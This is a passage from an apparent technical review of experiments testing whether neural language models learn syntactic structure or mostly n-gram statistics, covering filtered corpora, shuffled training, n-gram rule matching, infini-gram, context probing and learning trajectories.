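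| Subjects with a prepositional phrase | "A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear" | 81.3 → 58.1 | 82.1 → 74.2 |
| Subjects with a relative clause | "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer/suffers" | 69.3 → 61.0 | 69.7 → 60.9 |
| Words like "ever" after "only" | "Only/Even Bill would ever complain" | 98.4 → 91.5 | 92.4 → 63.1 |

Across all the targeted tests, accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points for the LSTMs and 4.6 for the transformers.

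The first row is the most relevant to n-grams, because a 5-gram model can normally solve these pairs by comparing bigrams. The filter removed "those horses" but left "that horses" in sentences like "She knew that horses bite", so a model that counted word pairs would, if anything, favour the wrong version. The networks lost only two or three points. They must have learned from other sentences that "horses" is plural, and from other nouns that "those" goes with plurals. But Pereira's bigram model over word classes could in principle do the same, so this is evidence that the networks generalise across words, not that they represent phrases.

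The sentences about the sketch are harder to explain with word classes, because the nearest noun always has the wrong number and the transformers still got 74% right. But the subject is also the first noun, and a network could have learned from the remaining sentences to make the verb agree with the first noun. The filter may also have left some direct evidence in the training data. Patil and colleagues say it checks for a subject attached to a verb, but the annotation scheme they used attaches the subject of "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" to the adjective. If the filter works exactly as described, it misses such sentences.

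Accuracy alone also understates the effect of filtering. For pairs such as "Ann thinks that she/herself looks like Sue", accuracy stayed at 100% after filtering, but the average difference in log-probability between the two versions fell from 8.3 to less than 5.

Patil and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers but not with n-gram models, so their results do not show how much of the remaining accuracy short word sequences could explain. Yang and colleagues did train 5-gram models in PoSH-Bench, and removing direct evidence had no consistent effect on the neural networks there either.

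### Finding the indirect evidence

If networks learn a pattern without direct evidence, they must learn it from other sentences. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for those sentences using the same corpus, filters and transformer design. They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained network's behaviour would change if one training sentence counted slightly more. For each of the 15 patterns, they ranked the training sentences by how much each one supported the grammatical choice in a sample of BLiMP pairs. They set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the network from scratch.

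Accuracy on other BLiMP pairs fell further than it did when 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies were removed. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points across the patterns, with a median of about 12. Sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test mattered less.

For "Raymond is selling this sketch", one influential sentence was "It is not positioned to compete with those products", where a demonstrative agrees with a noun that isn't in the test. For a reflexive separated from its subject by a relative clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". In the 11 patterns where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, the influential sentences met more of the filter's structural conditions than the random ones, by a median factor of 4.7.

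But these conditions can be simple. For the sketch example, the structural condition is a demonstrative before a noun, which a bigram over word classes could capture. Losses tended to be largest for patterns the network had barely learned. Dai and colleagues suggest that in these cases the network may depend on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface regularities. Because they used pairs from the same templates to choose the sentences and to test them, some of the effect may be specific to those templates rather than reflect grammar in general. They also did not check by hand how much direct evidence the filters had missed.

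The networks in both studies are tiny by current standards. Dai and colleagues trained 270 of them to check their method, which would be far too expensive with large models. They cite one study in which training data affected small and large models in similar ways. In another, the text that most influenced larger models shared fewer words with the prompt, so larger models may depend on different kinds of training text.

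### A rare construction

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) compared neural networks with n-gram models on phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. The 100-million-word corpus had 2,448 such phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances.

Each test item compared a correct phrase with four faulty ones. For "a beautiful five days", the faulty ones would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four, using SLOR to correct for length and word frequency. Transformers trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the 2,027 items, and those trained without any of the corpus's 2,448 phrases of this kind passed 47%.

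A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct phrase first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though all four involve the same correct phrase. The result of 47% is well above either figure.

Bigram and 4-gram models trained on the full corpus passed none of the items. So for every item, they scored at least one faulty version as high as the correct one or higher, though they may have scored the correct version higher in many of the separate comparisons.

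The search for these phrases could have missed a few, so Misra and Mahowald tested whether a few would matter. They replaced 300 of the phrases with an ungrammatical order, such as "five beautiful a days", and left the others in the corpus. This made almost no difference to the networks' results on either the ungrammatical order or the real construction. When they replaced all 2,448, the networks passed 37% of the tests for the ungrammatical order and about 43% of those for the real construction, even though only the ungrammatical order was in the training data, so something else in English must have favoured the real construction.

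To find out what, they removed related material as well and measured how the score of the correct phrases changed:

- Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference.
- Phrases such as "a few days", where "a" also comes before a plural noun, made a large difference.
- A broader group that also included sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", where a plural measure takes a singular verb, made a large difference too.
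- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do. Removing text until the two were equally common also lowered the score considerably.

Removing the same amount of text at random had less effect than the three changes that mattered. The scores of 4-gram models hardly changed, except when the researchers balanced adjectives and numerals.

That exception is evidence of partial reliance on n-grams, because the transformer's score changed when the frequency of certain word pairs changed and the test phrases stayed the same. The effect of "a few days" is different, since the 4-gram model could not use the similarity. But "a beautiful five days" is only four words long, and a model that counted sequences of word classes might carry over what it learned from "a few days". The transformers therefore generalised beyond the word sequences they had seen, but they need not have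 represented nested phrases to do so.

When the training text included the construction itself, removing related material mattered much less. Networks that saw the construction with many different adjectives and nouns generally gave new examples higher scores than networks that saw about as many examples with fewer different words.

### Shuffling the words

A more drastic change is to scramble every training sentence. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, did this with RoBERTa, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained one version on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order, and other versions with runs of two, three or four words kept together and the runs shuffled. They then trained every version further on particular tasks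 (fine-tuning), with the words in normal order.

The table shows three of these tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In PAWS, it judges whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. In CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the score is the correlation between its judgments and human judgments, multiplied by 100.

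| First training text | MNLI | PAWS | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 86.1 | 94.5 | 52 |
| Shuffled, four-word runs kept | 83.8 | 94.3 | 35 |
| Shuffled, two-word runs kept | 83.5 | 93.5 | 51 |
| Fully shuffled | 82.6 | 89.7 | 31 |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 | 1 |
| Normal order, but no position information | 63.4 | 57.2 | 2 |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, the fully shuffled version averaged only 3.3 points below the normal one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of what this kind of training contributes to such tasks comes from learning which words occur together. On PAWS, keeping pairs of words together during shuffling recovered about four-fifths of the points lost to full shuffling. The CoLA scores varied too much between runs to rank the versions reliably.

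The results are mostly evidence about the tasks. Fine-tuning used normal sentences, so a network could learn what it needed about word order at that stage. The network without position information could not learn word order even then, which may be why it did so badly. When Sinha and colleagues tested grammar using the networks' predictions, without further training, the networks trained on shuffled sentences did worse on tasks that depend on syntax.

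The shuffled text also kept some information about order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) points out that if researchers shuffle words before splitting them into fragments, each word's fragments stay adjacent and in order. A network can learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. Some information about position survives even if researchers split the words before shuffling. *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) attributes this to a link between word frequency and sentence length. Late positions exist only in long sentences, and some words are more common in long sentences than in short ones.

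Word order still matters for predicting text. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), shuffling the preceding tokens made a trained model's next-token predictions far worse. Kodner and Gupta's scrambled adaptation sentences led to a similar caution that a network can pass a supposedly syntactic test by learning which words go together.

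### Training against a trigram model

In *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020) fitted a trigram model to real text and used it to generate new text, such as "the organization's desire for pork tends to lock in business". Every three-word sequence in such text is plausible, but the whole often makes no sense. They then measured how well neural networks predicted the generated text.

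Networks that predicted real English better also predicted the trigram text better. This held for LSTMs as they gained parameters, training data and (up to a point) training time, and for larger versions of GPT-2. Wick and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely more on n-grams. But the trigram text contains many real English word sequences, so a network that also used syntax could show the same trend.

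Their second experiment is more informative. They used the trigram model as an "anti-model", a source of text that the network should learn not to predict. Ideally, training would make the real text as probable as possible and the generated text improbable. To do this one word at a time, they added a penalty to the usual loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −Σ log P(real word | earlier words) − α × Σ log(1 − P(generated word | earlier words))

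The first sum is the ordinary surprisal of the real text. The second grows as the network gives higher probability to the words the trigram model produced. With natural logarithms, a generated word adds about 2.3 to the second sum if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, but only about 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. α sets the strength of the penalty, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

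Wick and colleagues tested the method on Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, with an LSTM trained from scratch and a pretrained GPT-2 that they fine-tuned. The table gives the percentage of agreement errors, with α = 8 for the anti-model versions.

| Attractors | Test sentences | LSTM | LSTM with anti-model | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with anti-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,146,256 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
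| 1 | 51,714 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 9,151 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1,942 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 546 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 161 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The LSTM's errors fell by 46% in sentences with five attractors, but there are only 161 of these sentences, so that is about 10 fewer errors. With one attractor, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% across more than 50,000 sentences. This is much firmer evidence, and it suggests that trigram statistics had been causing some of the LSTM's mistakes.

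The penalty also made the LSTM worse on sentences without attractors, because the nearby words usually indicate the right verb form. These sentences are so common that the anti-model version made roughly 5,000 more errors than the ordinary LSTM across the table.

The method made little difference to GPT-2, whose errors had already fallen steeply with ordinary fine-tuning. It also failed to help a smaller LSTM on Marvin and Linzen's template sentences. With α = 8, that network's accuracy dropped from 72% to 62% on the pairs whose key word was in its vocabulary. The large LSTM's gains might come partly from training against unnatural text of any kind, since text from a bigram model also helped it, though less than trigram text.

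### Text that fits two rules

Researchers can also leave out of the training data the sentences that would distinguish a linear rule from a structural one, and see which rule a network learns. In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks to transform sentences, such as by turning statements into questions, using examples that fit both rules. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules give different results. Only networks with a tree structure built into them consistently followed the structural rule.

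Later studies found that ordinary networks can sometimes learn the structural rule too. Yamaguchi and colleagues list several factors that affect whether this happens, including the amount of disambiguating evidence, how deeply clauses are nested in the training sentences, and the training objective. Shikhar Murty and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers could learn the rule if training continued long after they had begun to overfit (to fit the training examples at the expense of new ones).

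In these studies, the evidence and the test were in the same language. Yamaguchi and colleagues separated them to see whether a network could learn that agreement depends on structure from one language and apply this in another. They trained networks with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on 50 million tokens of English, German, Russian or Japanese Wikipedia, and then on 50 million tokens of English. They froze the transformer's layers during the second stage, so only its representations of words could change.

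The English text in the second stage had no embedded clauses and no nouns between a subject and its verb, so it fitted both the rule "agree with the nearest noun" and the rule "agree with the subject". In one condition, the first-language text had the same restrictions. In the other, half of it was made up of sentences that had both an embedded clause and a noun between the subject and verb. The table shows accuracy on English agreement after both stages, averaged over three training runs. CLAMS has 50,400 template pairs, and the relevant part of MultiBLiMP has 130 pairs from natural text.

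| First language | CLAMS, without evidence | CLAMS, with evidence | MultiBLiMP, without evidence | MultiBLiMP, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 69.9 |
| German | 52.8 | 54.5 | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 60.5 |

On CLAMS, the gains from English and German were statistically credible, but those from Russian and Japanese were not. On MultiBLiMP, only the gain from English was statistically credible.

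The benefit also depended on shared vocabulary. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English in both stages but gave every token a new identity in the second, the gain on CLAMS shrank from 5.5 points to 0.8. Keeping just 1,000 tokens the same restored the gain. At least with frozen layers, then, whatever the network had learned about agreement helped little unless the two stages shared some tokens.

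The CLAMS scores do not show that the networks had learned the structural rule. In 22% of CLAMS pairs, the verb is inside a relative clause, as in "The farmer that the parents love", and its subject is the nearest noun. If CLAMS combines singular and plural nouns evenly, as Marvin and Linzen's templates do, a network that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would get all of these pairs and half of the rest right, for a score of 61%. That is about the same as the best CLAMS score in the table. A network that always matched the verb to the first noun would score 89%. Separate scores for each sentence type would show whether the evidence had made the networks rely less on the nearest noun, but a network that did so could still be following the first noun.

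## How closely n-gram rules match a trained model's predictions

Grammar tests and altered corpora cover only a few constructions. Researchers can also have a network trained on ordinary text predict every token of a new text, then count how often an n-gram model makes the same prediction. The great majority of these predictions have little to do with agreement or question formation. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, made this comparison with a large set of n-gram rules. Another method, described in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), is to correlate a network's probabilities with those of n-gram models.

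### Rules that keep, drop or marginalise each token

An ordinary n-gram model looks up the last few tokens exactly as they stand. Nguyen's rules can treat each token in the context in three ways:

- keep it (+)
- drop it, so that its neighbours close up as if it had never been there (−)
- marginalise it (\*), so that any token may stand in its place

A rule is a string of these symbols, one for each token. Applying it to a context gives a pattern, and the rule's prediction for the next token t comes from counting that pattern in the network's training data:

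P(t) = C(pattern, then t) / C(pattern, then any token)

Take the context "keys to the cabinet" and the rule + + + \*, which keeps three tokens and marginalises the last. The pattern is "keys to the (any token)". Suppose it occurs 40 times in an invented corpus, with "are" as the next token 6 times and "is" once. The rule then gives "are" a probability of 6/40, or 0.15, and "is" a probability of 1/40, or 0.025. Other rules make different predictions from the same context:

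| Rule | Pattern | Occurrences | "are" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | keys to the cabinet | 0 | none | none |
| + + + \* | keys to the (any token) | 40 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| + − − − | keys | 200 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| − + + + | to the cabinet | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |

To find the rule closest to the network, Nguyen used the variational distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q:

d(p, q) = ½ × Σ over tokens t of |p(t) − q(t)|

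This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the network gives "are" 0.20, "is" 0.05 and everything else 0.75. If we treat all the other tokens as one outcome, the network's distance from the second rule in the table is ½ × (0.05 + 0.025 + 0.075), or 0.075. The distances from the third and fourth rules are 0.09 and 0.20, so the second rule is the best match. Nguyen chose the best rule separately for each prediction, so it could change from one token to the next.

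### Agreement on children's stories and Wikipedia

The main experiment used a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Nguyen tested it on about 22,000 tokens from 100 stories outside the training data. The table gives the percentage of predictions where the chosen rule and the transformer had the same most probable token.

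| Longest context, in tokens | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all rules | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Best rule that only keeps or drops tokens | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Best suffix rule | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| One back-off model | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

A suffix rule keeps an unbroken run of the most recent tokens, as an ordinary n-gram model does. The back-off model always uses the longest such run that occurs in the training data, up to the length limit.

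One story contains the sentence "Roxy loved to climb". To predict the word after "loved to", the best rule used those two words and the full stop before the name, but accepted any token in place of "Roxy". Both the rule and the network predicted "play". Marginalising over the name thus lets the rule generalise crudely, because children in these stories love to play regardless of their names.

Nguyen trained a network with 1.4 billion parameters on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The best rule agreed with the network 68% of the time when Nguyen chose rules by the largest difference in any single token's probability, and 65% of the time when he used variational distance. The back-off model agreed with the network 44% of the time.

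Nguyen considers the 78% match for TinyStories remarkably high because the network predicted the actual next token only 69.6% of the time. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Nguyen chose each rule to fit the network's prediction, while the network had to predict the next token without seeing it.

### Choosing the rule afterwards

With seven tokens of context, there are hundreds of rules to choose from. Nguyen puts the number at 378, but counting the distinct rules by the paper's own definition gives 610. A larger set of rules is more likely to include one that fits, as with the oracle that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues built from two 5-gram models.

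Nguyen recognised this danger. A set with one rule for each word in the vocabulary, each giving its word a probability of 1, would always contain a rule with the same top prediction as the network. But those rules would be far from the network's full set of probabilities whenever the network gave several words substantial probability. The average distance between the network's predictions and the nearest of Nguyen's rules falls from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. The distance could not have risen, because adding rules never moves the nearest one further away, but the size of the fall shows that the rules often match more than the top word. The back-off model's average distance was 0.47.

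Nguyen also says that the rules describe the network's predictions but do not explain them, because the method gives no way to know in advance which rule will fit. In the cabinet example, the choice of rule depends on syntax. A network that identified "keys" as the subject would match a rule that keeps "keys", and one misled by "cabinet" would match the rule that keeps "to the cabinet", so both would count as agreeing with an n-gram rule.

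Longer sentences make the problem worse. Studdiford and Misra built their test sentences from a template that allows up to three phrases between the subject and the verb, as in "The old key near the doors behind the walls beside the gates". Here "key" is ten tokens before the verb, so changing it to "keys" does not change any seven-token rule's prediction. A network that has learned subject-verb agreement should switch from "is" to "are". No single seven-token rule could match both predictions, but one rule might match the first and another the second. The method could therefore show a perfect match with seven-token rules even though the network's predictions depend on a word that none of those rules can use.

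The back-off figure doesn't have this problem because its prediction method is fixed in advance. The back-off model always uses one of the suffix rules, so the nine-point gap between 56.7% and 65.6% comes entirely from choosing the suffix rule after seeing the network's prediction. The 56.7% figure is therefore the fairer estimate of how closely a fixed n-gram model resembles this network.

This estimate is probably low, though. If the longest matching context occurred only once, the back-off model gives the token that followed it a probability of 1. On Wikipedia, contexts longer than four tokens did not improve the back-off model's agreement with the network. A smoothed model that mixed long and short contexts would probably do better, but Nguyen left such models out for simplicity.

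Another option is to build an n-gram model to imitate a network. *On the N-gram Approximation of Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) describes two ways to do this with GPT-2. The first is to generate a large amount of text with GPT-2 and count the n-grams in it. The second is to take the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to words in a corpus and average them for each n-gram. Both methods produce a single model that can predict new text without anyone choosing a rule each time.

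### Predictions that stay the same between training runs

Nguyen also trained five copies of the TinyStories network that differed only in the order of their training data. Nguyen then measured how much the five networks' predictions differed from each other and from the best suffix rule on about 6,000 seven-token sequences from the training stories. Where the networks agreed closely, some suffix rule usually fitted their predictions well, even if the full sequence was rare in the training data.

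No single rule can be close to five very different predictions, so inconsistent predictions were bound to match n-gram rules poorly. But consistent predictions did not have to be close to an n-gram rule. Nguyen suggests that the consistent predictions are the ones that some statistic of the training data can describe, and that the others may be regarded as noise.

This still doesn't show that n-gram statistics caused the consistent predictions. After "Once upon a", any competent model predicts "time", so five networks and an n-gram rule will all agree, regardless of how each works.

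### Why a perfect model would also match

A model with the exact probabilities of English would resemble an n-gram model in many of its predictions. If it were given only the last three tokens, its best prediction would be the true probability of each token following those three. A 4-gram model estimates these probabilities by counting.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use this fact to measure the statistics of text. They write L(n) for a model's average surprisal when it has n tokens of context, and H(n) for the average surprisal under the true probabilities, the conditional entropy. Then

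L(n) ≥ H(n)

and a sufficiently large model reaches equality as its training data grows without limit. They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on increasing amounts of text, and for short contexts L(n) settled towards a limit. How quickly the loss fell with longer contexts was also consistent across the architectures, which suggests that it is a property of the text. A close match with n-gram probabilities in short contexts is therefore a sign that a model has learned its training data well, whatever else it has learned.

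Even a perfect model that uses the full context would often agree with the n-gram prediction, because the words before the n-gram often matter little to what comes next. It would differ whenever those words mattered.

Nguyen's comparison of model sizes also suggests that agreement with n-gram rules doesn't measure a failure to learn anything better, since agreement didn't fall as the networks improved. On Wikipedia, networks with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters predicted the actual next token 50.0%, 52.3% and 54.9% of the time, while their agreement with the best rule rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.0%.

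### N-grams of any length

Nguyen's seven-token window was short, and the corpora were small. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed both limits with a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a string are therefore adjacent in the list, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last. This takes less than about 20 milliseconds, however long the string is.

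The infini-gram model predicts the next token from the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in its corpus. Liu and colleagues tested it using 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test material. On text written by people, the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model trained on the same corpus. When the matching run was at least 15 tokens long, the infini-gram model's share rose above 75%.

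Liu and colleagues then had GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Llama-2 models continue documents from their first 50 tokens. Overall, the infini-gram model predicted these continuations about as well as it predicted human writing. Such agreement doesn't show that the models rely on n-grams instead of syntax, because the same reasoning would apply to the people who wrote the test documents. Only agreement well above this human baseline would suggest that a network follows n-grams more than its training text does. How the researchers chose tokens also mattered, since always taking the most probable one produced text that matched longer sequences in the corpus than human text did.

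The infini-gram and neural models also differed in which tokens they predicted well. Where Llama-2 gave the actual next token a very low probability, the infini-gram model still got more than 20% of tokens right. Mixing the infini-gram model's probabilities with those of the largest Llama-2 lowered perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20.

The result for GPT-J is more informative because it was trained on the Pile, the same collection that supplied the n-gram counts. Mixing in the infini-gram model's predictions lowered GPT-J's perplexity from 6.51 to 5.85, which would not have happened if GPT-J already reproduced those predictions. But in preliminary experiments using the mixture to generate text, the infini-gram model sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, and the text went off topic.

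### Tree-shaped models with a fixed window

A count-based model's predictions can differ from a network's because its window is too short or because the exact sequence in its window is too rare. In November 2026, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues separated these two causes in *What's in a Tree?* with a model they call a tree-gram. It represents each token in its window as a list of numbers, then repeatedly merges neighbouring representations to form a tree, which has five levels of merging for a window of 32 tokens. The setting n controls the length of the window, and d controls how much information each representation can hold.

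A tree-gram uses only the text inside its window, like any n-gram model, but it can apply what it learned from one sequence to similar ones, which a table of counts can't do. On TinyStories, tree-grams came close to the best available estimate of H(n) for windows of up to about eight tokens. Count-based models had more trouble as the window grew, since 60% of the eight-token sequences in the corpus occurred only once. A version of infini-gram with a limited window stopped improving after n = 4. Deep transformers did better than tree-grams at longer contexts, though Das and colleagues say better training methods might reduce the gap.

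When a count-based model matches a network poorly, the network may be making better use of the same short window. This is another reason to treat Nguyen's back-off figure as a low estimate of what short contexts can explain.

The trees do not show that the models use syntax. In the basic version, the tree groups tokens by their position in the window, regardless of the phrases they form. Das and colleagues tried seven shapes, and all reached nearly the same average loss, differing only in the last few positions. When the model could select a shape for each sequence, it concentrated on a small share of the 36,720 possible shapes, but which ones depended on the random starting point. If the model had learned English phrase structure, different runs should have settled on similar trees. Das and colleagues therefore draw no linguistic conclusions from the shapes.

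### Shortening the context

To find out how much context a network uses, researchers can also shorten its input and see which predictions change, without using an n-gram model at all. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, did this for every context length from 1 to 1,023 tokens. They compared the prediction from the last c tokens with the one from the longest context, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

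D(c) = Σ over tokens t of P_full(t) × log [P_full(t) / P_c(t)]

An earlier token's importance is how much D falls when that token is added to the context. Suppose a network sees only "to the cabinet" and gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "are" 0.1. Adding "keys" reverses these probabilities, and they don't change as more context is added. Counting only "is" and "are", D falls from about 2.5 bits to 0, so the importance of "keys" is about 2.5 bits. If the network had relied only on "cabinet", the importance of "keys" would be zero.

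Cífka and Liutkus tested two sizes of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J on eight documents. For most word classes, GPT-J's average loss stopped improving much after 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the main exception and continued to benefit from longer contexts, presumably because names tend to recur in a document.

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest context from which a model still confidently predicted the actual next token. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on documents that included government reports and book chapters. In sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of the predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens. These percentages exclude every case in which the model did not confidently predict the right token from the full context, so they describe the easier predictions.

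The shortest context in this experiment was 32 tokens, which is long enough for many complete sentences. It would fit "The keys to the cabinet in the hall of the house are", including the subject, "keys". A prediction that needs only a short context by this measure can therefore still depend on syntax.

Older studies that altered distant text have the same limitation. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) reports that local word order mattered to LSTMs only within the most recent 20 tokens. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) reports that transformers lost little predictive power when researchers deleted function words from distant context or shuffled words within small windows there. These models seem to have used distant text mainly for its vocabulary. But most subjects are close to their verbs, so agreement usually depends on recent text, where order still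 mattered. People also favor nearby words. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) found in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* that limiting models' access to context made them better at simulating how people read.

Results also depend on whether researchers compare only the top token or all the probabilities. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole set of probabilities to stay close to the full-context prediction, the models needed more context. Under their stricter threshold, many predictions from shorter documents needed either very little of the text or nearly all of it. Earlier words can thus change a prediction substantially without changing its top token, and Nguyen's agreement percentages would not reflect this.

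Vakilian and colleagues also tried to correct models' overreliance on nearby text. When a model's predictions from the full context differed enough from its predictions from the last 32 tokens, they raised the probability of tokens that the full context made more likely. For one model, Qwen2-7B, this raised the score on questions about stories, measured by overlap with the correct answer, from 33.6 to 38.5. The improvement suggests that some answers had relied too much on nearby text and too little on facts earlier in the story, but it doesn't show whether the same happens with grammar.

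### Testing where n-grams and structure disagree

For grammar, the informative predictions are again those where an n-gram model and the sentence's structure favour different words. Researchers have to fix the n-gram model before seeing the network's predictions, so that they can't pick a convenient rule afterwards.

Shortening the context can add causal evidence on the same items. If a network gives "are" and "is" the same probabilities after "to the cabinet" as after "The keys to the cabinet", it is not using "keys" to choose between them. A change in the probabilities is harder to interpret, because "to the cabinet" is a fragment and a good model might treat "cabinet" as a possible subject. Replacing "keys" with "key" in the full context avoids this difficulty. A network that uses the subject and one that follows the first-noun rule should both then change their preference from "are" to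 "is".

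## How n-gram-like predictions change during training

Most comparisons between neural networks and n-gram models use networks that have finished training. Researchers can also run the same comparison on checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, to see whether its predictions become more or less like those of an n-gram model.

At each training step, the network processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters slightly. Batches in the studies below range from a few thousand to 2 million tokens, so the same step number can correspond to very different amounts of text.

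### Word frequencies first, then bigrams

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained an LSTM, a transformer with GPT-2's design, and two networks that fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They tested each network at about 200 checkpoints. An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability, which is higher than the actual frequency of the rare word "lollipop". Early in training, the surprisal of "lollipop" therefore rose towards a value higher than a random guess would give, which suggests that the network was learning how common each word is.

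To check this for all predictions, Chang and Bergen used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Cífka and Liutkus used to compare long and short contexts. Chang and Bergen replaced the full-context prediction with the n-gram model's probabilities, and the short-context prediction with the network's.

The divergence, D, is zero when the two predictions match, and it grows when the network gives low probability to tokens that often come next in the corpus. In the invented corpus, "is" follows "cabinet" 20 times and "are" follows it once. Counting only these two words, the bigram probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. For an untrained network that gives each word a probability of 0.5, D is 0.72 bits. If the network learns the bigram probabilities exactly, D falls to 0. If it then learns to use "keys" to predict the verb and gives "are" a probability of 0.9 after "The keys to the cabinet", D rises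 to 2.9 bits.

All four networks approached the unigram probabilities (the frequencies of single tokens) early in training and then moved away. The bigram result is harder to interpret, because learning token frequencies also brings a network closer to the bigram probabilities. For left-to-right prediction, a network that predicted exactly the unigram probabilities would be 3.86 bits from the bigram ones on average. But the networks kept approaching the bigram probabilities after they had started to move away from the unigram ones, and moved away from the bigram probabilities somewhat later.

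An LSTM reads words in order, so it might start by learning from neighbouring words. The transformers had no built-in preference for them, because their information about word positions was random at first. Chang and Bergen suggest that this order of learning may come from the task of predicting words, regardless of architecture.

The unigram stage is a tiny part of training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with two models from Pythia, a family of transformers with public checkpoints. The 410-million-parameter model's predictions were closest to the unigram probabilities at step 256 of 143,000, and the 1-billion-parameter model's were closest at step 128. The first 256 steps still cover about half a billion tokens.

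### Longer n-grams

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a small GPT-2 five times, with different random starting points and data orders, and saved 222 checkpoints from each run. At each checkpoint, they correlated the network's surprisal on a million tokens with that of n-gram models. The correlation with the unigram model peaked at around step 1,000, followed by the correlations with the bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. Nguyen's training curves fit the same general progression.

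The text the networks generated also changed. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their continuations contained "of the first". By step 10,000, one network could continue "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life". The sampling method favoured the most probable tokens, so these examples exaggerate how repetitive the underlying predictions were.

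A token's surprisal sometimes falls during training and then rises again, meaning the network has become worse at predicting it. Chang and colleagues found that this happened less to tokens with a high 5-gram probability. They describe training as early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement of the predictions for improbable n-grams. If so, later training mostly preserves the n-gram predictions that were already good.

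### Grammar scores during training

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same progression in grammar. It measured the accuracy of small GPT-2 networks on each of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs at checkpoints throughout training. It then correlated these scores with those of simpler models to see whether the same sets were easy and hard for both.

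The simplest of these was a unigram model, which ignores context. It got every pair right in seven sets and every pair wrong in eight, because in each of those sets the same side of the pair always has the more common words. The network's scores correlated strongly with the unigram model's at first, but the correlation soon dropped. Even at the start, the network was not simply a unigram model, since it did well on four of the eight sets that the unigram model failed completely.

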